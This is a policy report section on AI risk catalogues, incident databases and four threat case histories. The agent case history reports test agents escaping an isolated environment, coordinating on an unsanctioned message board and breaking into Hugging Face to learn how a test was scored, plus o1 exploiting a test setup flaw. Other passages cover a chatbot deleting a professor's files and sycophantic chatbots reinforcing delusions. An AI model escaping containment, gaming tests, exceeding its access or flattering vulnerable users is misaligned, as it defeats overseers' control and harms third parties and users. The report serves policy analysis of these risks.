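Documents in the repository cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all. In the April 2025 version, 63% mentioned unfair discrimination and 59% mentioned loss of privacy, but only 21% mentioned competitive races between developers. By 2026, multi-agent risks appeared in 7% of documents and AI welfare in 3% (two documents).

The order also depends on whether one counts risks or documents. In April 2025, toxic content made up 8% of the risks and loss of privacy 5%, although far more documents mentioned privacy. Multi-agent risks and false information each made up about 3%, but the multi-agent entries came from only three documents. A single long report on a narrow subject can make that subject look widely discussed.

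Even the share of documents is a poor guide to importance. Of the 65 documents, 20 used a narrative review of existing literature, the most common method, and another 25 didn't explain their method in any detail. When one review borrows a risk from another, the repository counts it twice, though the second mention adds no new evidence. Of the 47 documents in the 2026 version that specify a type of AI, 23 are about large language models or generative AI, topics that give little reason to discuss what happens when agents from different companies interact.

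The problem is worse for emerging risks, because a risk that researchers noticed last year has had little time to appear in anyone's classification. A ministry that ranked risks by how often documents mention them would put discrimination, which researchers have studied for years, far above collusion between agents. That might be the right order, but the frequencies don't show that it is. The repository does not score likelihood or severity, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. Experts later ranked the 24 subdomains in a separate survey.

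Low coverage is a better guide to where more research might help. If only a few documents discuss multi-agent risks while companies are rapidly deploying agents, a research funder has good reason to ask whether anyone is studying those risks properly.

### Listing sources of risk, or tracing pathways

In 2024, Gipiškis and colleagues published a catalogue of risk sources and countermeasures for general-purpose AI. A risk source is something that can give rise to harm, such as poor training data. Slattery and colleagues say that their database, the MIT repository, doesn't distinguish a source, such as a badly trained AI system, from the harm it causes. In the delusion example, training that rewards agreement would be a source, and less sycophantic training would be a countermeasure.

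A catalogue of sources is more useful to an engineer, who can change a model's training but can't directly change what a user believes. It could also replace several harms with one shared source. But one harm often has several sources, so the list could also get longer. For false information alone, Slattery and colleagues list noisy training data, randomness in how models choose words, outdated knowledge and sycophancy. I expect this approach to reorganise the list rather than slow its growth.

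Chin's 2025 paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes something quite different. Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. Two of these, intent and entity, also appear in the MIT classification by cause. The paper then maps the pathway by which a risk could lead to harm. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, Chin applies the method to six risks:

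- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- sudden loss of control
- gradual loss of control
- environmental risk
- geopolitical risk

Delusions aren't on that list, but the method could work for them. Training rewards agreement, a user describes a false belief, the chatbot confirms it, and the user stops listening to other people and then stops taking his medication. The four entries would become steps in one pathway, and someone could intervene at each step. A new document about sycophantic chatbots could then be added as evidence for an existing step instead of as a new entry.

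Recording pathways instead of headings could slow the growth of the list, but only if the people who run the catalogue check each new warning against existing pathways. Otherwise they would add a new pathway for every variation of the same story. Recording pathways would also take more work than copying headings, which takes minutes, because each pathway requires evidence that one step leads to the next. When there is little evidence for a risk, a neat diagram could make a guess look like an established mechanism.

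Neither design has shortened the MIT list so far. The team added both documents to the repository as sources. Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue appears to be one of the nine documents that account for the increase of about 600 risks in April 2025.

### The case for a long list, and how to shorten it

The best argument for a long list is that short ones leave risks out. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reported that even the most thorough document missed about 30% of the risks. That figure seems to refer to subdomains rather than single risks, since the best early document covered 16 of 23 subdomains. By April 2025 the catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues had covered 20 of 24, still leaving out unequal performance across groups, the loss of a shared reality, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. The MIT team had started from Weidinger and colleagues' six areas,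 which had a bigger gap. None of them corresponded to AI system safety, which became the domain with the most entries.

A catalogue can also give people a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean keeping a model from leaking personal data or being free from government surveillance, so two agencies that promise to protect privacy may be planning different work. The repository doesn't entirely solve this problem, even for its own labels. Subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons in the 2026 article but fraud and scams on the project's website, so officials should cite a subdomain's name as well as its number.

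A long list, however, takes up attention that could go to the worst risks. An official who spent one hour on each of the 1,725 entries would need about a year of full-time work, much of it spent reading the same warnings again. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist instead. This is much more practical, but a company could still put as much effort into a minor problem as a catastrophic one and claim to have been thorough.

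I think the long list is worth keeping as an archive, as long as governments don't use it as a to-do list. For that, they need a second, much shorter list in which each distinct risk appears once, with links to all the entries that describe it. Entries could count as one risk if they describe the same harm to the same people and require the same response. By that test, a chatbot that confirms a delusion and one that encourages a user to act on it might stay separate, while three differently worded warnings about sycophancy would become one.

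An editor who merges the entries "the model discriminates" and "developers chose biased data" may lose the only wording that identifies who should fix the problem. Two people should therefore decide on each merge independently and discuss any disagreements, and editors should keep the original entries available so that others can undo the merge.

The catalogue also needs a rule for retiring entries. The initiative's version history lists only additions. An editor could immediately drop from the headline count the 87 entries that don't meet the team's definition of a risk. After that, the editor could retire risks that meet IRGC's grounds for removal from a watch list, or whose proposed mechanism is later found not to work. Each retired risk should keep its date and the reason for its removal, because an old danger can return with a new product.

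## Databases of recorded AI incidents

Incident databases list reported cases of AI going wrong, while risk catalogues also cover what could go wrong. Policymakers mainly use three public incident databases: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Their counts aren't independent, because MIT's tracker reclassifies the entries in the AI Incident Database, and both that database and the OECD's monitor depend heavily on press reports.

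### From news report to coded entry

On 9 November 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor got the files back, but the monitor still classed the event as an incident with harm to property. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a story like this becomes an entry in five steps:

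1. Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, groups articles about the same event and tags the events that involve AI.
2. A small AI model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and filters out those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides the label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
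4. Another model, o3-mini, reads three articles from leading outlets, writes a title and summary, and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity.
5. The software finds the 10 existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The last step is meant to remove duplicates, but it misses some. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. A story that returns to the news when a trial begins could therefore count twice. On 4 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, caused by investors' fears that AI could break its encryption. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

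The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, instead relies on members of the public and experts to submit reports and on editors to check whether AI was sufficiently involved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting records as better but slower to appear. Editors can also group several reports under one incident number, which keeps heavy press coverage from inflating the count.

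Database editors have to decide what counts as a single incident. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), one entry covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, while two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago have an entry each. Counting entries would therefore make the robots look like the bigger problem. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviewed more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

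MIT's tracker is meant to make these records easier to compare. Simon Mylius, the researcher who developed it, told TIME that the database's loose structure makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns". In the tracker, an AI model sorts each incident by the same causes and subjects as MIT's risk repository. The model also scores each of 10 types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*.

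These scores are much less exact than they look. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently scored 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Several AI models agreed at least that well with the scores the experts settled on after discussion. That is encouraging for the models, but it mostly reflects how little the experts had agreed with each other. Because the test covered only 10 incidents, a larger one could also give very different results. An official who filters the tracker for "severe" incidents should read the borderline cases too.

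### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025 the OECD published a standard set of questions for reports of AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on the questions before they build their own reporting systems, because aligning those systems afterwards would be expensive. The framework is meant to help countries learn from harm that occurs in other countries. Each government still decides how to respond.

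The OECD team collected 88 possible fields from four existing sources, including its own monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it, for example as a direct cause or through human error
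- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, from "hazard" through "serious incident" to "disaster"
- the type of harm, such as physical, psychological or economic

The optional fields include the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company that made or used it. It makes sense not to require these from everyone, since a victim may not know which model a scammer used, but a complete report might then not show when or where the harm happened, or which product caused it. Nobody can calculate a trend from undated reports, and a regulator can't tell that five complaints concern the same chatbot if the reports don't name it. A country that adopts the framework could fix this by making those four fields mandatory whenever the reporter knows the answer, and Perset and colleagues expect some users of the framework to add mandatory fields.

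It is unclear which governments, if any, have since adopted the framework. The OECD's policy database entry, *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, lists it as active and non-binding, so a national authority could use some of the fields without announcing it. The clearest user so far is the OECD itself, which takes some of its monitor's fields from the framework. The OECD is also developing a form for the public to submit reports in the same format. Until that form opens, the framework will have had little testing with the people meant to fill it in.

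### The latest counts

Both collections have grown quickly. The yearly figures for the AI Incident Database come from Stanford HAI, and those for the OECD's monitor come from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China.

| Database | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 233 | 362 | 257 entries added from February to July |
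| OECD monitor (incidents and hazards) | About 2,700 | About 4,600 | More than 4,600 from January to August |

The first row rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025 and the second by about 70%. The 2026 figure in the first row comes from the database's entry numbers and isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because many of the new entries concern older events.

The OECD's total reached about 19,660 on 5 December 2026, up from about 18,935 on 10 November. That is about 29 new entries a day, roughly 50% more than the daily average of about 19 from January to August. The OECD has been reprocessing older events, which could account for some of the increase.

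Fraud is the clearest example of a rising harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, as did harm that people caused intentionally. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents. The share of incidents in which an AI system wasn't capable or robust enough has fallen, but their number may still have risen because the total grew so much.

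The newest entries fit this pattern. Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, sorted the 148 entries added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest were:

- scams and impersonation (27 entries)
- political influence operations (25)
- errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records (19)
- robots, driverless cars and other physical systems (18)

Another 11 entries concerned AI agents and cybersecurity, and 11 concerned chatbots linked to delusions, self-harm or violence.

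### Why a rising count is hard to read

Suppose people use an AI system 10 million times in one year, and a database records 100 incidents. The next year they use it 30 million times, and the database records 200. Incidents have doubled but use has tripled, so the rate has fallen by a third, from 10 per million uses to about 6.7. A newspaper could truthfully report the doubling even though the product had become safer per use.

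Whether the count or the rate of incidents matters more depends on the decision. A police force that has to help the victims needs to plan for 200 cases, whatever the rate, but a regulator checking whether companies' safeguards are working needs the rate. For most AI harms, nobody can calculate it. The UN panel's figure of over a billion weekly users covers conversational AI, but many recorded incidents involve driverless cars, facial recognition or deepfake tools. The figure also doesn't measure how much each person uses AI, so someone who asks a chatbot one question in a week may count the same as someone running an agent that takes thousands of actions.

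A survey of companies by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey produced different results from either database. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents increased mainly at companies that were already having them. The survey excluded China and relied on managers to know about incidents and admit to them.

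The OECD's monitor counts incidents and hazards reported in the news, so its count can rise with press attention, and journalists have been writing much more about AI. The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. That doesn't show that AI is getting safer, since a wave of articles about AI companies' profits would also lower the share. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others decline, but a theme's share can also fall because editors lose interest in it.

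Warnings can raise the count too. Of the first eight entries dated 5 December 2026, five were hazards, including a speech about catastrophic risks from AI by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and a warning about human extinction from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. An official who cites the rising number of "incidents and hazards" to show that such warnings are justified is partly citing the warnings themselves. Officials can avoid this by counting only incidents, which the monitor's search allows. By that measure, Stanford HAI found a peak of 435 in January 2026.

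The OECD replaced its older classification software with large language models in November 2024, partway through the period covered by the table above. It is applying the new method to earlier events, but until it finishes, part of the rise from 2024 to 2025 could be due to the change. Recent entries also mention categories that the published method doesn't list, such as "Beneficial Use", so the OECD has probably changed the classifier again.

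**Language and location.** Stanford HAI says that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media. The OECD's monitor covers many languages, which should help, but it still misses places where the press rarely reports on AI. Fourteen of the 25 political entries in Atherton's roundup concern Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had largely ignored. This search probably explains Kosovo's large share, and other countries might have just as many cases if someone looked.

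**Delay.** Entries can appear years after the event. For example, the same roundup includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021. Because late additions mean the most recent year is always incomplete, the true rise in reportable incidents from 2024 to 2025 may be larger than 55%. Most of the other problems instead make a rise look bigger than it was.

**Slow or invisible harms.** Someone who loses money to a deepfake usually finds out and may tell a reporter, but a job applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejects may never learn that a program was involved. Only five of the 148 new entries concern jobs, pay, prices or profiling. Gradual harms are even harder to record because they don't happen on a particular day, as when a student who relies on a chatbot slowly loses the ability to write an essay. The OECD's software looks for events in the news, so it is poorly suited to finding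 them.

Companies have little reason to publicise their own failures, and the public databases have no access to their internal records. If the survey's 8% applied to just 10,000 companies, 800 of them would have had at least one incident in 2025, which is more than twice the number of incidents the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide.

### What the records can and can't tell a government

The databases are most useful for harms that are frequent and easy to see. Atherton's list includes deepfakes of the Canadian and Irish prime ministers, the governor of the Bank of England and a British consumer journalist, all used in investment scams. Even without knowing the exact rate of such scams, a consumer protection agency can see how they work, warn people and ask social media companies why they keep running the advertisements. Judges could similarly learn from the many entries about lawyers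 who cited cases that AI had invented.

One well-documented case in the records is also enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, even if the database has missed many others.

Incident databases are nearly useless for estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe. The AI Incident Database has existed for about six years. If an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be a 94% chance of seeing none in six years. If the yearly chance were 5%, the chance of seeing none would still be 74%. We should therefore expect to see no catastrophe in either case, although a government would want to prepare very differently for the two. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely because the technology is changing so quickly.

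Incident databases also miss harms that have no precedent, and their coding categories mostly come from past cases. The OECD's framework does have a field for incidents in which several AI systems interact, a danger with few recorded examples. But the field is optional, and a victim would rarely know that a second system was involved.

### Recording near misses

Records of near misses could fill part of this gap. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, and they can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents, as the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* points out, so aviation investigators don't have to wait for press coverage to learn of them.

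Most AI near misses stay hidden, and the public hears about one mainly when an outsider sees it. If a permission check had stopped PocketOS's agent, the only trace might have been a line in the company's logs. In December 2026, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer who had used AI-generated pictures. The OECD's monitor classed this as an incident, as it had the Copilot flaw, although it described the harm as "narrowly averted".

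Even the correct label, "hazard", would not have helped much, because that category also includes Tallinn's warning and news about military robots. The common reporting framework has the same weakness, with no separate severity level for near misses. Adding one would be easy, but recording what prevented the harm would be even more useful, because other banks could copy it. In this case, it was an alert bank clerk. The closest existing field is for the actions people took, and it is optional.

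Collecting the reports is harder than designing the form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries and identifies choices a government must make, including whether reporters can stay anonymous and whether reports go to a regulator or another agency. An engineer will probably speak more freely about a mistake to an agency that can't fine the company. But such an agency can't force anyone to fix the problem, so it needs a way to share the lesson without exposing the person who reported it.

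The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Where such systems exist, governments should be careful about comparing companies by how many incidents and near misses they report. A company that reports 50 near misses may be checking its logs more thoroughly than one that reports none, and if regulators count those reports against it, the company will have a reason to stop looking.

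## Case histories of four threats, from first warning to response

An incident database can record when a harm happened, but usually not how long people had known it might happen. One way to measure this is to compare five dates for a single threat: the first published warning, the first documented harm, the first entry in a major expert report or catalogue, the first official action, and the first binding rule in force.

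The table traces four threats from first warning to response, up to 6 December 2026. "Official action" means an order, investigation, formal warning or new law aimed at the threat. Each date marks the earliest clear example from any country, so most governments took longer.

| Threat | Warning | Documented harm | Report or catalogue | Official action | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | December 2017 | August 2024 | March 2019 | July 2019 |
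| Chatbots linked to delusions and self-harm | October 2020 | March 2023 | August 2024 | February 2023 | November 2025 |
| AI agents breaking out of a test | 2008 in theory, September 2024 in practice | July 2026 | August 2024 | September 2026 | August 2025, if the EU's AI Act covers tests |
| AI-found weaknesses in cryptography | July 2026 | None known | July 2026 | December 2026 | None aimed at AI, but a rule about quantum computers starts in January 2027 |

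The catalogue dates are the least informative. Three of them are August 2024 because MIT's risk repository first came out that month. Its entry for sexual deepfakes came five years after the first law against them, so a ministry that waited for a catalogue entry could have responded very late.

### Sexual deepfakes

In December 2017, Samantha Cole reported in Motherboard, a technology magazine, that a Reddit user was using freely available AI software to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos. The videos were already online, so her article was both a warning and a record of harm. Within two months, an app let people without programming skills do the same.

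Politicians took deepfakes seriously quite early, but many worried mainly about elections and national security, even though pornographic deepfakes were already a common harm. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic.

Virginia was the first, or nearly the first, to act. In March 2019, its governor signed a law that extended the state's ban on sharing intimate images to fake ones. The law took effect that July, 19 months after Cole's article. The main cause of the delay was that many laws against "revenge porn" covered only real images, so the police often had no offence to charge.

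Better wording could have avoided the problem. In August 2017, four months before Cole's article, New South Wales in Australia brought in a law on intimate images that also covered altered ones. Because the drafters defined the offence by what an image appears to show, whatever software made it, they didn't need to foresee deepfakes.

Elsewhere, the response took much longer. England and Wales made sharing sexual deepfakes a specific crime in January 2024 and made creating them one in early 2026. The United States had no federal ban until May 2025, seven years and five months after the first warning. The law that introduced the ban gave online platforms another year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

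These laws haven't ended the abuse. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation within about two weeks. It could move that fast because Parliament had already given it responsibility for online safety and powers to investigate.

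### Chatbots linked to delusions and self-harm

In October 2020 the French health company Nabla published a test of GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. A mock patient asked whether they should kill themselves, and the model answered that they should. This was a clear public warning two years before ChatGPT came out, but it involved no real patient, and readers could easily treat it as only a reason not to use GPT-3 in medicine.

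In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. It was the first widely reported death of this kind. His widow blamed the chatbot, and although her account can't prove what caused his death, it showed that the danger was no longer hypothetical.

Warnings about delusions came later. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He presented this as a hypothesis, but there had already been a likely case. In December 2021 a man entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A court heard in July 2023 that he had been psychotic and had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot that encouraged him. The break-in happened 20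 months before Østergaard's warning, but hardly anyone could have known about the chatbot's role until the hearing.

Better evidence came in 2026, when Hamilton Morrin and colleagues published a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. They concluded that chatbots may reinforce delusional beliefs, especially in people who are already vulnerable. It remains unclear whether chatbots can cause psychosis in people without that vulnerability. The review had to rely heavily on press reports, which rarely include a full medical history.

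Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, help explain how this might happen. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make them more sycophantic without meaning to. But the participants discussed ordinary quarrels, so the experiments don't show how often sycophancy leads to delusions.

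The companies had better data on how many people were at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them may have turned to ChatGPT because they were already in distress, so the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made them suicidal. A health ministry could have used this number years earlier, but outside researchers had no way to calculate it.

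The first official action came in February 2023, a month before the Belgian report, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. The authority had no special power over chatbots or mental health, so it used privacy law.

In the United States, bereaved families sued before most regulators acted. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025. That September, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked seven companies for information about companion chatbots. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, a few months after Utah and Illinois passed narrower rules on mental health chatbots and AI therapy. California's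 law on AI companions took effect in January 2026.

Getting from Nabla's test to New York's law took five years, mainly because no agency was clearly responsible. Medical regulators usually decide whether a product is a medical device by what its maker says it is for, and a general chatbot isn't sold as therapy even if many people use it that way. New York acted without the evidence from the *Science* experiments, which came out after its law took effect.

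### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or data. Agents with those abilities could have done far more damage, for example at a hospital.

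Researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour for 18 years. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, "will try to break into other machines". OpenAI itself gave a more practical warning in September 2024, 22 months before the incident, when it reported a small, harmless version of the same behaviour. Its safety report on the o1 model described a hacking exercise in which the target was broken, but the model got the answer anyway by exploiting a mistake in how OpenAI had set up the test.

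The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

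Official responses came quickly once the incident was public:

- **21 July:** OpenAI announces an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its own report on the incident.
- **September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation, and serves a subpoena on the 30th. The UN panel publishes its brief on the case.
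- **Mid-October:** The European Commission has reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.
- **16 November:** California sues OpenAI.
- **4 December:** Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

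The lawsuit came 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. California sued under its general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it didn't need a new AI law, but the penalties weren't designed for this kind of case. Xinhua reports that they are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter much more than the penalties.

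California says its investigation found that OpenAI had acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, at least 53 were missing from any database that relies on public reports. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

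OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's disclosures partly support this reply. But if California's numbers are right, OpenAI's public reports left out most of the cases.

The EU AI Act's duties for powerful models began in August 2025, but the Commission did not get its main enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption excludes such tests, which would mean the Act covers a model that escapes after release but not one that escapes during a test.

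The delay happened mainly because the people who received the warning didn't act on it strongly enough. OpenAI had described the behaviour in its own report but still relied on an environment that agents could leave. The delay was also partly due to the fact that no regulator was responsible for checking the environment before the test started.

### Weaknesses in cryptography found by AI

Cryptography keeps bank logins, private messages and software updates secure. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a paper that tests AI models on code-breaking, points out that if someone finds a shortcut, every system that uses the method becomes vulnerable at once.

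Governments have worried for decades that quantum computers could break encryption. In 1994 the computer scientist Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough one could break RSA, a widely used encryption method. This led to "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on other mathematical problems. AI adds a different danger because it might find shortcuts for breaking encryption that work on ordinary computers.

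Until recently there was little reason to expect AI to break encryption soon. In March 2026, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* concluded that language models "fail comprehensively" at breaking encryption algorithms. It cited a test of 18 models, none of which had any success against properly implemented modern encryption. An official who read the paper that spring would reasonably have ranked the threat near the bottom.

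Four months later, on 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks that the company's Mythos Preview model had found. One attack targeted HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method that had survived two years of expert review. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

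No real system was at risk, because nobody was using HAWK yet. The other main attack was on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) summarizes the code-breaking benchmark, in which five leading models broke 65% to 86% of the methods in the first tier. The models also found flaws that the researchers believed were previously unknown.

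An entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), classed Anthropic's results as a hazard, which fits the OECD's definition. In September, a commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), warned that AI might eventually break public-key encryption altogether and suggested that a lab that discovered this might have to keep it secret.

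Part of that came true within three months. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for code-breaking and the security of classified systems, told operators of those systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which the three federal cybersecurity bodies issued the same day, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

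Neither statement named the affected methods. A cryptography researcher told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

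The NSA's advisory came 127 days after Anthropic's July report. The time the government took to warn people about the secret weaknesses is a separate interval. Outsiders can't tell whether it was a week or a few months, because the companies say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them promptly.

There is a good reason for secrecy, since details would help attackers before defenders can replace the affected methods. But secrecy also makes those replacements harder to plan. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the agency in charge of civilian cryptography standards, named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December. People had to guess from experts' hints, and he fears that they will rush complicated upgrades and break important systems. A hospital with a small IT team, for example, can't easily decide what to replace first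 without knowing which algorithms are weak.

The new Cryptography Incident Review Group might help with this. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that 21 cryptographers set it up in late November to assess new attacks and advise on disclosure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the group reviewed separate research that Anthropic published on 30 November. Such a group is useful to have before a crisis, although this one was set up only days before that research was published.

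No one has documented harm yet, but it may already have started. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If someone copied a company's messages in 2026 and read them in 2032, the harm would have started six years before anyone could document it.

Replacing the old methods will be the slowest part. New algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to integrate, according to NIST figures that AI Frontiers cites. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems by mid-2027. Few organisations, however, have their resources.

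The binding rules mostly predate the AI discoveries. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says a presidential order also moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin say the same order keeps 2035 for the full move but sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Suppliers can check the order itself before planning around either date.

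Governments' work to prepare for quantum computers therefore gave the response to AI-found weaknesses a head start. Without that work, there would have been no finished standards to switch to in December 2026.

### What caused the delays

| Threat | Warning to harm | Warning to official action | Warning to binding rule | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | None | 15 months | 19 months | No legal power |
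| Chatbots | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 3 months | 5 years | No responsible body |
| Agents escaping a test | 18 years, or 22 months from the first practical sign | 18 years, or 2 years | 17 years, or 11 months, if the EU's Act applies | A warning not taken seriously enough |
| Cryptography | No known harm | 4 months | No AI-specific rule yet | Secrecy and slow replacement |

All four threats had a warning, though the warning about delusions came after a likely case. This is partly because it's easy to find a warning once you know what happened. An official reading Omohundro's paper in 2008 would have had no practical way to act on it, though it looks prophetic now. The 2024 report on o1 is a fairer starting point, since it described a real model and a problem that engineers could fix.

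The causes call for different remedies. A deepfake victim in 2018 whose local law covered only real images needed a definition of the offence that included fake ones, and more research would not have helped her. For chatbots, a government could have named one agency to collect complaints long before it knew how common the harm was. For agents, someone outside the company could have checked the test environment before the test began.

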